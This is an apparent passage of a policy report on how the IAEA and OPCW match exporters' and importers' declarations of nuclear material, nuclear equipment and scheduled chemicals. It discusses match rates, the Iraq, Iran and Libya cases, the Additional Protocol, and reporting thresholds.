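The IAEA found no sign of diversion in any of these areas. It evaluated the balances of 85 areas in 53 facilities that year, so if all 21 were among them, about a quarter had this problem. A significant shipper/receiver difference is therefore a reason to check the scales before suspecting theft.

Inspectors can measure the material and seal the container before it leaves, which provides a figure that neither company controls. The seal makes it hard to open the container without leaving traces, though it doesn't prevent theft. If another inspector finds the seal intact on arrival, the first measurement is still good evidence of what is inside. In routine visits, inspectors also compare shipping invoices with the plant's books, and the books with the reports the state sent to the IAEA. Matching reports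 are much stronger evidence after these visits.

### Match rates from 1982 to 2016

Nardi published these results for international shipments as of the end of May 1986. The machine's share is the percentage of all matched records that the machine matched.

| Year of shipment | Shipment records | Matched by machine | Matched by hand | Machine's share | Unmatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
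| 1982 | 19,600 | 2,995 | 16,309 | 16% | 296 |
| 1983 | 20,116 | 2,824 | 17,116 | 14% | 176 |
| 1984 | 20,295 | 5,474 | 14,568 | 27% | 253 |
| 1985 | 20,670 | 5,416 | 13,390 | 29% | 1,864 |
| 1986, to May | 3,533 | 720 | 943 | 43% | 1,870 |

For the three complete years, between 0.9% and 1.5% of records remained unmatched. The figures for 1985 and 1986 look much worse because many receipt reports had not yet reached the IAEA. A cargo might spend weeks at sea, and the recipient then had up to two months to report it. The high share of matches made by software in 1986 is probably misleading too, since software pairs the easy records first and analysts take longer to match the rest.

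The share matched by machine nearly doubled between 1983 and 1984. Nardi does not explain why, but states may have begun to follow the advice of a consultants' meeting in late 1981, which urged them to agree on how to identify batches. Differing batch names were the main obstacle to machine matching, because recipients often did not know the shipper's name for a batch or needed a name that fitted their own operations.

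The analysts could not match some shipments either, for two main reasons. The recipient might have sent its report late or not at all, leaving no receipt to find. Or the reports might have been incomplete or inconsistent, as with the wrong country code in the example above.

Nardi wrote that the unmatched records from 1982 to the third quarter of 1985 involved far less than a significant quantity. He did not specify whether he meant each record or all of them together, which matters because hundreds of small gaps could add up to a large one.

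The number of records is also a poor measure of the amount of material at stake, because one shipment usually needs several records. For unirradiated material, the 1985 records covered 42 shipments of plutonium totalling 1,051 kg, 23 of highly enriched uranium totalling 231 kg, and 479 of uranium enriched to less than 20% totalling 1,805 tonnes. The average plutonium shipment held 25 kg, or about three significant quantities. Losing track of one such shipment would be far more serious than losing track of a hundred laboratory samples. By 1986 the IAEA had begun processing tiny shipments, such as milligram samples, separately so that they would not delay work on important ones.

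Researchers then largely neglected the subject for almost 30 years. Work in 2013 revealed problems with how slow matching was and how much effort it took, and in 2014 Gilligan, Oakberg and Whitaker presented a new US-funded study at an IAEA symposium. In their 2016 review, Gilligan and colleagues estimated that about 900,000 transactions were reported each year, about 500,000 of them domestic or foreign transfers. The software matched about 95% of the domestic transfers and 25% of the foreign ones.

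The match rate for foreign transfers was therefore no better in 2016 than in 1984, when the software matched 27% of all international records. But there were far more reports to match. By 2016, the IAEA received about a quarter as many transactions in a single year as the 3.5 million or so records it had accumulated over 25 years of reporting by 1986. Gilligan and colleagues do not divide the 500,000 transfers into domestic and foreign. If one in ten crossed a border, analysts would have had to match about 37,500 foreign transfers by hand each year, plus 22,500 domestic ones.

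The large gap between the two rates probably has an administrative cause. For a domestic transfer, one national authority receives both reports, so it can impose one set of codes and correct errors before the IAEA sees them. A foreign transfer involves two authorities that may never communicate with each other. The 95% rate therefore reflects consistent record-keeping more than honest reporting.

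Gilligan and colleagues blamed the delays in matching mainly on inaccurate reports rather than late ones. Trade with nuclear-weapon states caused some of the trouble because these states report voluntarily. One side may therefore report a transfer that the other leaves out, and nuclear-weapon states do not have to provide all the data the software uses. Some transfers had stayed unmatched for decades, and officials find cases harder to resolve as they age.

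They did not say how many transfers were still unmatched after the analysts had finished, so their figures don't show whether the 98% and 99% of the early 1980s still held. They suggested listing unmatched transfers by country in the IAEA's annual safeguards report, to embarrass governments into clearing them up. The 2016 rates appear to be the latest published. A 2019 study gives the same 95% and 25%, but takes them from earlier work.

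### Names, containers and contacts

The simplest remedy is for recipients to report the shipper's batch name. *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness* (Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg, 2015) notes that the IAEA already encourages recipients to add it beside their own batch name, with mixed success. This needs no new law, and plants can keep their own numbering. It also removes the most common obstacle to machine matching and, unlike copying the shipper's weight, doesn't make the receipt less independent.

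Container numbers would also help match shipments with receipts. A cylinder of uranium hexafluoride keeps its number throughout the journey, even if the two plants use different names for the batch inside. As of 2015, states did not have to report these numbers, and Whitaker and colleagues proposed linking them to batch names to help the software find matches. The numbers would be particularly helpful when a plant combined or split batches, as long as it recorded which containers the material came from. They would not show whether someone had emptied and refilled a cylinder.

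The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* lists projects for which the agency wanted outside help. They include tracking individual cylinders and using the data to evaluate shipper/receiver differences at enrichment and conversion plants. The IAEA ranked cylinder tracking as "important", one level below "critical".

Direct contact between national authorities predates both proposals. After a second consultants' meeting in 1984, the IAEA began to circulate a list of officials whom governments could call about a shipment. In 2016 Gilligan and colleagues were still advising each authority to set up a shared email address for such questions, so that they would be answered even after an official changed jobs. They also wanted a secure web portal through which states could communicate with the IAEA and one another. Officials can correct a wrong country code by phone in minutes,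 as they could in the example of A and B, but only if those at both ends have the time and authority to do so.

Better checks before submission would prevent more errors. In 2019, IAEA staff found that authorities in 20 states with at least one safeguarded facility had limited ability to validate the data their plants reported. By 2022 the IAEA had a State Declarations Portal for exchanging information with governments. It planned to add automatic checks of new reports against past data, with easy-to-understand error messages. Such a check could flag a sudden shipment to a country that had never bought fuel from A, but it would miss a wrong country code if that code belonged to a regular customer.

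In 2022, the IAEA still received declarations on paper and wanted software to read them, because staff could make errors when typing them in. It also planned to create a set of invented accounts, with cross-border transfers and deliberate inconsistencies, to train people in transit matching. The IAEA said the greatest challenge for this work was securing steady funding and staff for computing.

Data analysis could help governments identify which partners, plants or materials cause repeated matching failures. Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues (2018) looked for factors that influence whether matching succeeds in the American experience, in *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics*. The United States had exported more than 380,000 tonnes of nuclear material to over 45 countries since the mid-1950s, so even a modest failure rate would leave its officials with many unmatched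 shipments to investigate.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Advanced Algorithms for Scrutiny of Mandatory State Reports Declarations to the IAEA* draws on work from 2022 that went beyond comparing pairs of reports, treating a state's entire fuel cycle as a single system and searching for unusual relationships in how material moved through it. If two companies had agreed on a false delivery, for instance, their reports would match, but the recipient's later production might not fit the fuel it claimed to have received. Such a mismatch would be indirect evidence, and plants also behave unusually when they break down or change suppliers.

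### The 2019 shared-ledger prototype

In *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*, Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues (2019) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, tried a different technology, a blockchain. This is a ledger that several parties share and that links its entries cryptographically, so that nobody can change an old entry without leaving evidence. In an earlier study, the laboratory had considered seven uses for such ledgers in safeguards, and transit matching looked promising because it met six of eight criteria.

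In the prototype, national authorities post shipments and receipts as they occur instead of in a monthly report. The software compares each new receipt with the open shipments and scores a pair only if the batch name, element and material balance areas fit. The score starts at 1, and the software subtracts penalties for differences in mass, dates and number of items. Users set the weight of each penalty and how large a difference to ignore. The initial allowance between shipment and receipt is 60 days.

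A high score makes the pair a match, and a lower one makes it a partial match. The penalties remain visible, which is more useful than a plain failure because an inspector can tell whether an item is missing or a delivery was late. But scoring begins only after the batch names agree, so it cannot solve the most common problem in foreign trade, and the reactor fuel that B renamed would never receive a score.

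Frazar and colleagues claimed three benefits for the ledger, and by their own account only one requires a blockchain:

| Claimed benefit | Does it need a blockchain? |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier detection, because the software tries to match each entry at once | No, ordinary workflow software can do this |
| Better-directed inspections, because each attempted match receives a score | No, ordinary workflow software can do this |
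| More confidence in the IAEA's conclusions, because nobody can secretly alter the record of matches | Yes, according to Frazar and colleagues |

Even the third answer may overstate the blockchain's value. If the IAEA digitally signed each entry and gave the states concerned a dated copy, they could detect later changes without a blockchain. A tamper-proof record also preserves any false reports entered in it. The main weaknesses in transit matching are missing receipts, wrong codes and inconsistent names, all of which arise before an entry reaches the ledger.

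Frazar and colleagues tested the prototype only on simulated transactions between eight material balance areas. These included split and combined batches, but not the changes that plants make to batches after delivery. The team reports no match rate for the prototype, so the test provides no evidence that a ledger would improve on the 25% match rate for real foreign transfers.

Confidentiality was another difficulty. The team wanted participants to see only that an area had posted an entry on a certain date and whether the entry had a match. Only the IAEA and the states concerned would see weights and other details. The development tool could not do this, because its software could find matches only if every national authority could read the others' records. Frazar and colleagues considered that unworkable under present safeguards. The IAEA's central database avoids the problem because only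 the IAEA needs to see both reports.

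## Unreported imports found after 1991, and paired notices for equipment and dual-use goods

Transit matching requires a report from at least one side. Iraq, Iran and Libya each imported uranium without telling the IAEA, and when the supplier didn't report the export either, the agency's analysts had no entry to match. All three countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised to account for their nuclear material. The IAEA learned of the purchases years later by other means, and governments responded by extending trade reports to cover nuclear equipment as well as material. The Security Council also brought dual-use goods under international reporting, but only for Iraq (from 1996) and Iran (from 2016).

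### Iraq's uranium purchases, 1979 to 1982

Iraq bought uranium from four countries in two and a half years. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, a chapter from the US-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, lists the purchases that Iraq eventually declared:

| Supplier | Date | Material | Did the IAEA receive notice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | December 1979 and May 1982 | 12.3 tonnes of uranium dioxide, in depleted, natural and low-enriched forms | Yes, the material was under safeguards |
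| Portugal | June 1980 | 138 tonnes of yellowcake | Yes |
| Niger | February 1981 | Yellowcake | Yes |
| Niger | March 1981 | Yellowcake (199.9 tonnes of uranium in the two Niger cargoes together) | No |
| Brazil | September 1981 | 8 tonnes of natural uranium dioxide | No |
| Brazil | January 1982 | 21 tonnes of natural uranium dioxide | No |
| Portugal | May and June 1982 | 148 tonnes of yellowcake | No |

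Iraq plainly knew how to report imports, since it told the IAEA about the first Portuguese cargo within nine days. It also reported the February cargo from Niger, but not the one five weeks later. Yellowcake falls under the weaker rules for less refined uranium, so the Survey Group marks all of it as outside safeguards. An importer must normally still file a short report.

The Brazilian purchase was a more serious omission. Uranium dioxide is the compound in most reactor fuel, and if Brazil's was pure enough for fuel, it came under full accounting. The January 1982 cargo alone held about 18.5 tonnes of uranium, or 1.85 effective kilograms. If the material was fuel-grade, Iraq would have had to notify the IAEA in advance as well as list the import in its monthly accounts.

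Most of the suppliers had no duty to report, and without one they could not have exposed these omissions. Brazil stayed outside the treaty until 1998 and owed no report on uranium it had produced itself. Interviews published by the Wilson Center support the account of a sale, although the sources differ on whether Brazil sent uranium dioxide or trioxide. Niger joined the treaty in 1992 but still had no safeguards agreement in force in 2003. That year, an IAEA spokesman told The Washington Times (2003) that the agency began tracking uranium only once it was in a form suitable for reactor fuel. The newspaper explained that the agency relied on the governments of importing countries for yellowcake from Niger. This arrangement gives no protection against an importer that wants to hide its purchases.

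Portugal, by contrast, had joined the treaty in 1977, so it had to report to the IAEA any yellowcake it sent to another non-nuclear-weapon state. Of Iraq's purchases, matching was therefore most likely to catch the Portuguese cargoes of 1982. Even then, an analyst would have had no fixed deadline after which to treat a missing Iraqi report as suspicious.

The purchases came to light because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In April 1991, Security Council resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its nuclear materials and hand them over to the IAEA. Iraq at first concealed its enrichment programme. During the second inspection, Iraqis removed material from a site against the chief inspector's orders. The IAEA reported that year that photographs strengthened the inspectors' suspicion that the material came from undeclared enrichment work. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that by July a third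 team had found that Iraq had built up a large stock of natural uranium through imports and local production.

Trade reports cannot reveal material that a country produces itself. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, which dealt with the inspectors, gave its own totals in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997). Of 539 tonnes of uranium, 168 tonnes came from a domestic plant that extracted it from phosphoric acid. Even perfect reports from every supplier would have missed this uranium, which made up nearly a third of the stock.

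The totals are also hard to reconcile. The Directorate counted 338 tonnes of imported yellowcake, while the Survey Group counted about 486. The Survey Group's figure mixes two measures, adding the gross weight of the Portuguese yellowcake to the uranium content of the cargoes from Niger. Counting only uranium content gives about 413 tonnes, still 75 more than the Directorate's figure. That gap need not mean that uranium was missing. The IAEA told the Security Council in October 1997 that it held all the uranium compounds Iraq was known to have procured, according to an extract reprinted in the Parliament of Australia's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

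### Iran's import from China in 1991

In 1991 Iran bought a much smaller amount, in forms better suited to experiments. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) lists three compounds of natural uranium: 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride (the feed for enrichment plants), 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride (from which metal can be made) and 400 kg of uranium dioxide. The agency did not name the supplier, but according to the environmental group Bellona, Iran's nuclear chief, Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, publicly acknowledged that it was China.

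Iran argued that its safeguards agreement required no report on imports of less than one effective kilogram. It told the IAEA's Board that the whole purchase came to 0.13 effective kilograms, which is correct for the roughly 1,330 kg of uranium in the three compounds. But the threshold applies only to advance notice. The IAEA replied that Iran had to enter imports of such refined material in its accounts, whatever the amount. Iran filed the missing report on 15 April 2003, more than 11 years late.

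China had no corresponding duty. It had not yet joined the treaty, and in its letter of November 1991 it volunteered to report only transfers above one effective kilogram. The sale to Iran was below that threshold, so China would not have reported it even if it had taken place after the letter. China closed this gap in July 1993, when it promised to report all its trade in nuclear material.

The IAEA uncovered the import through something like a slow, manual version of transit matching. It repeatedly asked the supplier about certain transfers to Iran, and the supplier eventually confirmed them. The agency then asked Iran, which acknowledged the import when the IAEA's director general visited in February 2003. By then Iran had converted most of the tetrafluoride into uranium metal at an undeclared laboratory. The IAEA noted that neither Iran's existing reactors nor its planned ones needed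 metal fuel.

Ordinary matching could have raised the same question in 1991 or 1992 if China had reported the shipment. The shipment would have appeared in an import communication, and Iran would have had to enter the material in its books, deny the delivery or leave an unmatched record. An unmatched record might not have seemed urgent, because the IAEA's significant quantity for natural uranium is ten tonnes and Iran had bought about an eighth of that. Nardi reassured readers in 1986 that unmatched records involved far less than a significant quantity, and Iran's import would have looked harmless by the same measure.

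Inspectors learned more from a still smaller gap. In March 2003 they noticed that a small cylinder of hexafluoride weighed less than Iran had declared. Iranian officials said that 1.9 kg had escaped through leaking valves on two cylinders. That is 0.19% of the hexafluoride, which would attract little attention in a comparison of shipping weights. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* reports that later that year Iran admitted to testing centrifuges with small amounts of the gas from China. Iran had previously claimed that the tests were simulations without nuclear material.

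### Libya and the Khan network

Libya's supplier was a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's enrichment work and sold the technology abroad through middlemen. The network delivered two small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride in September 2000 and a large one, holding about 1.7 tonnes, in February 2001.

Libya was required to report each delivery to the IAEA but reported none. It had also failed to report an import of hexafluoride in 1985 (IAEA 2008). On 10 March 2004 the IAEA's Board found that Libya's past failures were non-compliance. The Board asked the director general to inform the Security Council, but the IAEA sent the case "for information purposes only" because Libya was by then cooperating (IAEA 2004).

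Whether the exporter had to report the shipment depends on where the gas came from, which was uncertain for some time. According to the Arms Control Association, Malaysian police in 2004 cited American and British intelligence officials who said that uranium hexafluoride had gone from Pakistan to Libya in 2001. An IAEA official told the association that the agency also had uncorroborated information pointing to North Korea. In August 2004 the IAEA still said that the origin needed further work. Pakistan had never joined the treaty and would not have had to report material outside safeguards. North Korea was still a member in 2001, with a comprehensive agreement, so it would have had to report the export, but it was unlikely to disclose its own smuggling.

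Matching could not have caught these deliveries, because both sides of the trade hid them. Libya disclosed the material after announcing in December 2003 that it would give up its weapons programmes. In October of that year, American and British intelligence had helped divert a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port, where officials removed thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The parts had been made in Malaysia and had changed ships in Dubai. No treaty then required Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates to report such an export to the IAEA.

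### Reports on nuclear equipment

A hidden enrichment plant needs machines as well as uranium. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq signed contracts before 1991 with several European firms for manufacturing technology and critical equipment for its centrifuges. The standard safeguards agreement did not require governments to tell the IAEA about such sales, because it covered nuclear material and the places that held it.

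*Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, argued that making sure a state had no hidden nuclear plants probably mattered more than small improvements in accounting at known ones, and saw this as the main lesson of Iraq. It also warned that the IAEA was not an intelligence organisation and would depend on what governments told it.

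In February 1993 the IAEA's Board approved a scheme under which states could volunteer information about nuclear material they did not already have to report, and about trade in listed nuclear equipment and in materials such as heavy water. The scheme could bring in supplier states that had no comprehensive safeguards agreement, such as China, which promised in July 1993 to take part. But a participating state could omit a transfer without breaking any agreement, and a secret buyer had no reason to take part.

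The Additional Protocol made some of these reports compulsory for states that accept it. The Board approved the model text in May 1997, and the protocol is now in force in more than 140 states. Article 2.a.(ix) divides the duties unequally:

- **The exporting state** reports every export of the goods listed in Annex II of the protocol. It gives their identity and quantity, the date of export, and the place where the buyer intends to use them. It sends these reports every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end.
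- **The importing state** reports nothing of its own accord. If the IAEA asks, it has 60 days to confirm what the exporter reported.

The importer's confirmation may not be due until almost seven months after the equipment leaves. If it leaves on 2 January, the exporter's report is due by 30 May, and if the IAEA asks the importer about it on 1 June, the answer is due by 31 July. The confirmation is still useful because the protocol lets inspectors seek access to the place the importer has identified.

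Annex II leaves out most dual-use goods. It lists nuclear reactors, reprocessing equipment, centrifuge parts and other items designed or prepared for nuclear work, as well as heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite. The protocol has no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, which includes precision machine tools and carbon-fibre winding machines. A state must therefore report the export of a carbon-fibre centrifuge rotor but not of a winding machine that could make hundreds of them.

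A careful buyer can exploit this gap by choosing what to import. Before 1991 Iraq concentrated on centrifuges with carbon-fibre rotors. If a country in the same position today bought the fibre and the winding machine and made the rotors itself, it and the exporting country could both comply with the protocol, and the IAEA would receive no report of the purchases.

### Paired notices for goods sold to Iraq

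The Security Council set controls on Iraq's imports of dual-use goods in resolution 1051, adopted on 27 March 1996. Iraq had been under a trade embargo since 1990, and the Council wanted controls that would still work once normal trade resumed. It assigned this work to a joint unit of the IAEA and the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), the body that inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes.

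A sale of a listed machine went through these steps:

1. Iraq notifies the joint unit that it plans to import the machine.
2. The exporter's government sends the unit its own notice of the intended sale.
3. The unit compares the notices and passes the information to inspectors in Iraq.
4. Inspectors can examine the machine when it arrives and visit the plant that uses it.
5. Iraq includes the machine in its regular declarations about the plant, so inspectors can check later whether it is still there.

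This was the fullest form of matched declarations that any international body had applied to dual-use goods. Inspectors also checked what happened to the goods after delivery. The Council stressed that the mechanism supplied information and was not an international licensing system, so the joint unit could not itself forbid a legitimate sale.

The mechanism built on a large inspection effort already under way. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate wrote in September 1997 that the IAEA had made more than 1,000 monitoring inspections since August 1994, most of them without notice. Iraq was also submitting declarations every six months on nearly 160 sites, with detailed equipment inventories. The Directorate cited these figures to argue for ending the embargo, so it had an interest in making the monitoring look thorough. But the IAEA also reported in October 1997 that all known dual-use equipment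 from Iraq's enrichment research was under continuing monitoring. The agency sent its findings to the Security Council in the half-yearly reports required by resolution 1051, such as the *Fourth consolidated report of the Director General* (1997).

The full system ran for less than three years. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. Exporting governments still had to send notices, but UN weapons inspectors could no longer check whether a machine had reached the declared plant. Meanwhile, the UN's oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy civilian goods, had increased the trade that officials had to examine. In 2002 the Security Council had the IAEA and UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, screen proposed contracts under that programme for items on a list of sensitive goods. Because this screening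 took place before the sale, it could not replace inspection visits.

Iraq also bought goods outside the official channels. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that Iraq had illegally imported 380 rocket engines, and that some prohibited imports had arrived as recently as December 2002. Inspectors learned of these imports only after returning to Iraq.

An unreported import can be hard to interpret, as a shipment of aluminium tubes shows. The tubes were 81 mm in diameter and made of a high-strength alloy, and the IAEA's monitoring plan for Iraq listed such tubes because they could serve as centrifuge rotors. Foreign authorities seized the shipment in June 2001, and the US government later presented the purchase as evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

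The Iraq Survey Group concluded after the war that the tubes were most likely for conventional rockets. Iraq already had an 81 mm rocket, and officials who had worked on it gave the same explanation. The Survey Group found no sign of a centrifuge designed for tubes of that size. But it also found that Iraq had earlier made rockets from tubes that fell short of the specifications it later demanded, and that senior officials contradicted one another about how they had reacted to the seizure. Before the invasion, on 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director general had told the Council that nothing indicated Iraq had tried to import the tubes for centrifuges.

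Notices from both sides, followed by visits to the rocket factory, might have settled the matter much sooner. But Iraq had reason to hide the purchase even if the goods had no nuclear purpose, because the arms embargo also banned imports for conventional rockets. So a missing notice could show that Iraq was evading controls, but not which weapons the goods were for.

The mechanism lost its purpose after the 2003 invasion. The Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate and the IAEA's special mandate in Iraq in June 2007. In December 2010, it lifted the remaining 1991 restrictions on Iraq's civil nuclear activities. Iraq brought an Additional Protocol into force in 2012, so it now has the same limited duty to confirm imports as other states with such a protocol.

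### The procurement channel for Iran

The system for Iran relied more on approval before the sale. Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Security Council resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and allowed other countries to sell Iran listed nuclear goods if the Council approved each sale in advance. This procurement channel opened when the deal took effect in January 2016. It covered both parts of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, including dual-use goods, and any other item that the exporting state thought could help Iran with enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water in breach of the deal. Some nuclear transfers, such as equipment for light-water reactors, needed no advance approval.

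The exporting government had to send the Security Council a proposal that described the goods, named the companies on both sides, stated where and how the buyer would use the goods, and included an end-use certificate signed by an Iranian authority. A working group of the countries in the deal, including Iran, normally had 20 working days to review the proposal, or 30 if a member asked for more time. If the group recommended approval, the sale could go ahead unless the Council adopted a resolution against it within five working days.

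The exporting state had to notify the Security Council within ten days of delivery. It also had to notify the IAEA if the goods were on the suppliers' lists. Iran had agreed to let the IAEA visit the places where it used specialised nuclear goods. The exporting state had the right to check the use of dual-use goods itself, with help from experts if necessary.

Iran therefore gave its account of the sale mainly by signing the end-use certificate before the goods left. It had no general duty to notify the Council separately that they had arrived. If an exporter reported delivering ten vacuum pumps, nobody automatically received an Iranian document to check that number against. The exporter could visit the plant and count the pumps, but a seller that wants more business may be reluctant to press its customer.

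In return, the channel let inspectors ask to see the approval for any listed machine they found that Iran had imported after January 2016. Unless an exemption applied, a missing approval was itself evidence of a violation, so nobody had to search another country's records for a possible match. This check worked only for goods that someone found. The UN Secretary-General's reports on the resolution described governments seizing dual-use goods bound for Iran that had never gone through the channel.

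Exporting governments submitted only a few dozen proposals over the channel's life, and the Security Council approved more than half. The low number could mean that Iran bought few listed goods, that its buyers avoided the channel, or that exporters avoided Iran. American policy certainly discouraged legitimate trade. After the United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, a company with the Council's approval could still face punishment in the American market.

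The channel for approving sales closed in 2025. Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the deal and in August began the procedure for restoring earlier UN sanctions. They hold that those sanctions, including the ban on supplying the listed goods, returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move and hold that resolution 2231 and its restrictions expired on 18 October 2025. The two sides disagree about whether a ban now applies, but on either view the channel no longer operates.

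### Whether one report is enough

Governments designed the Additional Protocol's trade reports while the nuclear industry was complaining about paperwork and commercial secrets. In an article published by the IAEA (1996), Bruno Pellaud, then head of its safeguards department, responded to operators' warnings that collecting information for the new measures would take considerable effort and interfere with their plants. He said they would need to provide only common information, with infrequent updates. He expected most of the work to fall on governments, which might not know much about companies that handled no nuclear material.

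That difficulty is a good argument for requiring reports only from the exporter. A state that controls exports already has the licence application, so it knows what the goods are and who is buying them. Many states keep no similar records of imports. To report every imported valve or machine tool on a control list, they would have to train customs officers to recognise these goods or make thousands of ordinary manufacturers file returns.

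Commercial secrecy supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. An exporter's report already tells the IAEA what the goods are and where they are meant to be used, so a second report on the same sale reveals little more. But an importer's full set of reports would show all its foreign suppliers in one place, which would interest a competitor. The IAEA can restrict access to this information, as it does with reports on nuclear material.

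Operators had also feared that inconsistencies would discredit them and nuclear power as a whole. Pellaud said that the IAEA had resolved many inconsistencies without much publicity, usually by talking to the operators and governments. But the more reports the agency collects, the more of these conversations it needs. If importers' paperwork were as inconsistent as it is for nuclear material, reports from both sides could produce more false alarms than analysts could check.

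Export reports alone can still expose an importer that hides a purchase, as long as the supplier's country reports the sale honestly. If a German company sells centrifuge parts to a country with no declared enrichment programme, Germany's report is grounds for suspicion even without a matching report from the buyer. The IAEA can compare it with what the buyer has declared about its nuclear plants and research. Export reports therefore cover the case that worried governments most after 1991, a secret programme in the importing country.

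The weakness is that the IAEA can request confirmation only of sales it already knows about, so these requests cannot reveal an export that the exporter failed to report. A routine report from the importer could reveal it, even if the exporter left it out by mistake.

Two sets of reports also let analysts estimate how many shipments neither side reported. Suppose exporters report 950 shipments, importers report 900, and 855 appear on both lists. Importers have then reported 90% of the known exports, and if they reported the same share of all shipments, the true total is 1,000. The two lists together contain 995 different shipments, so about five are missing from both. With the exporters' list alone, analysts couldn't tell whether 950 was nearly all the trade or half of it. The estimate assumes that the two sides omit shipments independently, so it can count careless omissions but not smuggling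 that a buyer and seller plan together.

A stricter duty to report imports would not have changed the outcome of any of the three uranium cases, because Iraq, Iran and Libya already had reporting duties and ignored them. The most useful missing reports were those of suppliers such as Brazil and China, which had no duty to report at the time. For nuclear equipment, then, the protocol's priority on the exporter's report was probably right if only one side's report could be required.

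An exporter's report is much less informative for dual-use goods than for specialized nuclear equipment. A shipment of centrifuge parts is suspicious in itself, but a machine tool may make car parts for 20 years, so someone has to check how the buyer uses it. Iraq allowed such checks because it had lost a war and needed the embargo lifted, and Iran agreed to them in exchange for sanctions relief. Most countries that buy machine tools face no comparable pressure, which helps explain why governments have not extended either system to the rest of the world.

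## Why most chemical transfer reports fail to match

Chemicals are the main dual-use goods for which governments worldwide report both exports and imports. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, requires these reports, and the OPCW's Technical Secretariat in The Hague compares them. The two sides' figures usually disagree. In the latest annual figures, for trade in 2023, 70% of the cases large enough to compare did not match.

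### Rules for the three schedules

The convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, along with some of their closest ingredients. These chemicals have few uses outside research, medicine and defence against chemical attack. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, including flame-retardant ingredients like the one in the invented example of the 100 drums. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and factories now use to make plastics.

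The exporting and importing governments must both notify the Secretariat at least 30 days before transferring a Schedule 1 chemical. (For tiny medical samples of one toxin, saxitoxin, they can give notice as late as the time of transfer.) After the year ends, each government also declares each transfer separately, with its quantity, recipient and purpose. The Secretariat should therefore have four reports of each shipment.

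For Schedules 2 and 3, governments give no advance notice of trade with other members. Within 90 days of the end of the year, each reports how much of each chemical it exported to and imported from each partner country. It has to do this only if its total exports or imports of the chemical exceed a threshold:

| Chemicals | Yearly total that a government need not declare |
| --- | --- |
| BZ, an incapacitating agent in Schedule 2 | up to 1 kg |
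| The other toxic chemicals in part A of Schedule 2 | up to 100 kg |
| Part B of Schedule 2, mostly ingredients of weapons | up to 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3 | up to 30 tonnes |

The Secretariat uses the same thresholds to decide what counts as a mismatch. According to the Stimson Center, a mismatch exists if one country declares exports above the threshold and its partner declares no imports, or if both declare the trade but their figures differ by more than the threshold. The threshold doesn't change with the amount traded. A 31-tonne gap in a Schedule 3 chemical is a mismatch whether the two countries traded 40 tonnes or 40,000, though it is less than 0.1% of the larger amount. Countries that trade large amounts can therefore produce mismatches through relatively small errors in weighing or bookkeeping.

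Exports to countries outside the convention have no second report. For 2023, seven member states declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three such countries. The recipient government must certify that the chemicals are for permitted uses, but it doesn't send the OPCW import figures to compare with the exporter's.

### What a yearly total hides

Yearly totals can match even when a whole cargo is missing. Suppose A sells B a Schedule 2 chemical, and in August thieves steal a cargo of 100 drums, 25 tonnes in all, on its way to B. The other cargoes arrive, but two of them are at sea over the New Year.

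| Cargo | In A's exports for the year | In B's imports for the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left A last December, reached B in January | 0 (A declared it last year) | 45 tonnes |
| Left A and reached B in April | 30 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| Left A in August, stolen on the way | 25 tonnes | 0 |
| Left A in December, will reach B next January | 20 tonnes | 0 (B will declare it next year) |
| **Total** | **75 tonnes** | **75 tonnes** |

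The Secretariat sees two totals of 75 tonnes and has no reason to question them. With a report for each shipment, an analyst would match the January receipt to the previous December's shipment, match the two April entries to each other, and expect the last cargo to arrive in the new year. The August cargo would remain unmatched.

The theft could still come to light if the two governments told the Secretariat about both year-end cargoes. Counting shipments by departure date shows that B received only 50 of the 75 tonnes, which reveals the 25-tonne shortfall. Correcting for differences in timing can therefore expose a real loss that they had cancelled out. However, not all governments report such cargoes. In a 2017 questionnaire, the Secretariat was still asking members whether they did and, if not, whether they could.

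When totals disagree, the Secretariat has little information to help it find the cause. It doesn't know how many shipments make up each total, when they left or which companies sent them. IAEA analysts can search a country's receipts for a nuclear shipment with a matching date and weight, but the Secretariat has to write to both governments and wait for them to search their own files.

The comparison also comes late. Exporting governments don't have to declare a year's chemical exports until the end of March the following year, so if thieves steal a cargo in early January, the declaration covering it may not arrive for nearly 15 months. Under the 30-day rule for nuclear material, the wait is about two months at most.

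### The mismatch rate since 2019

The Stimson Center published the figures for 2019, and the OPCW's annual reports, OPCW (2024) and OPCW (2025), give those for 2022 and 2023. All cover trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states.

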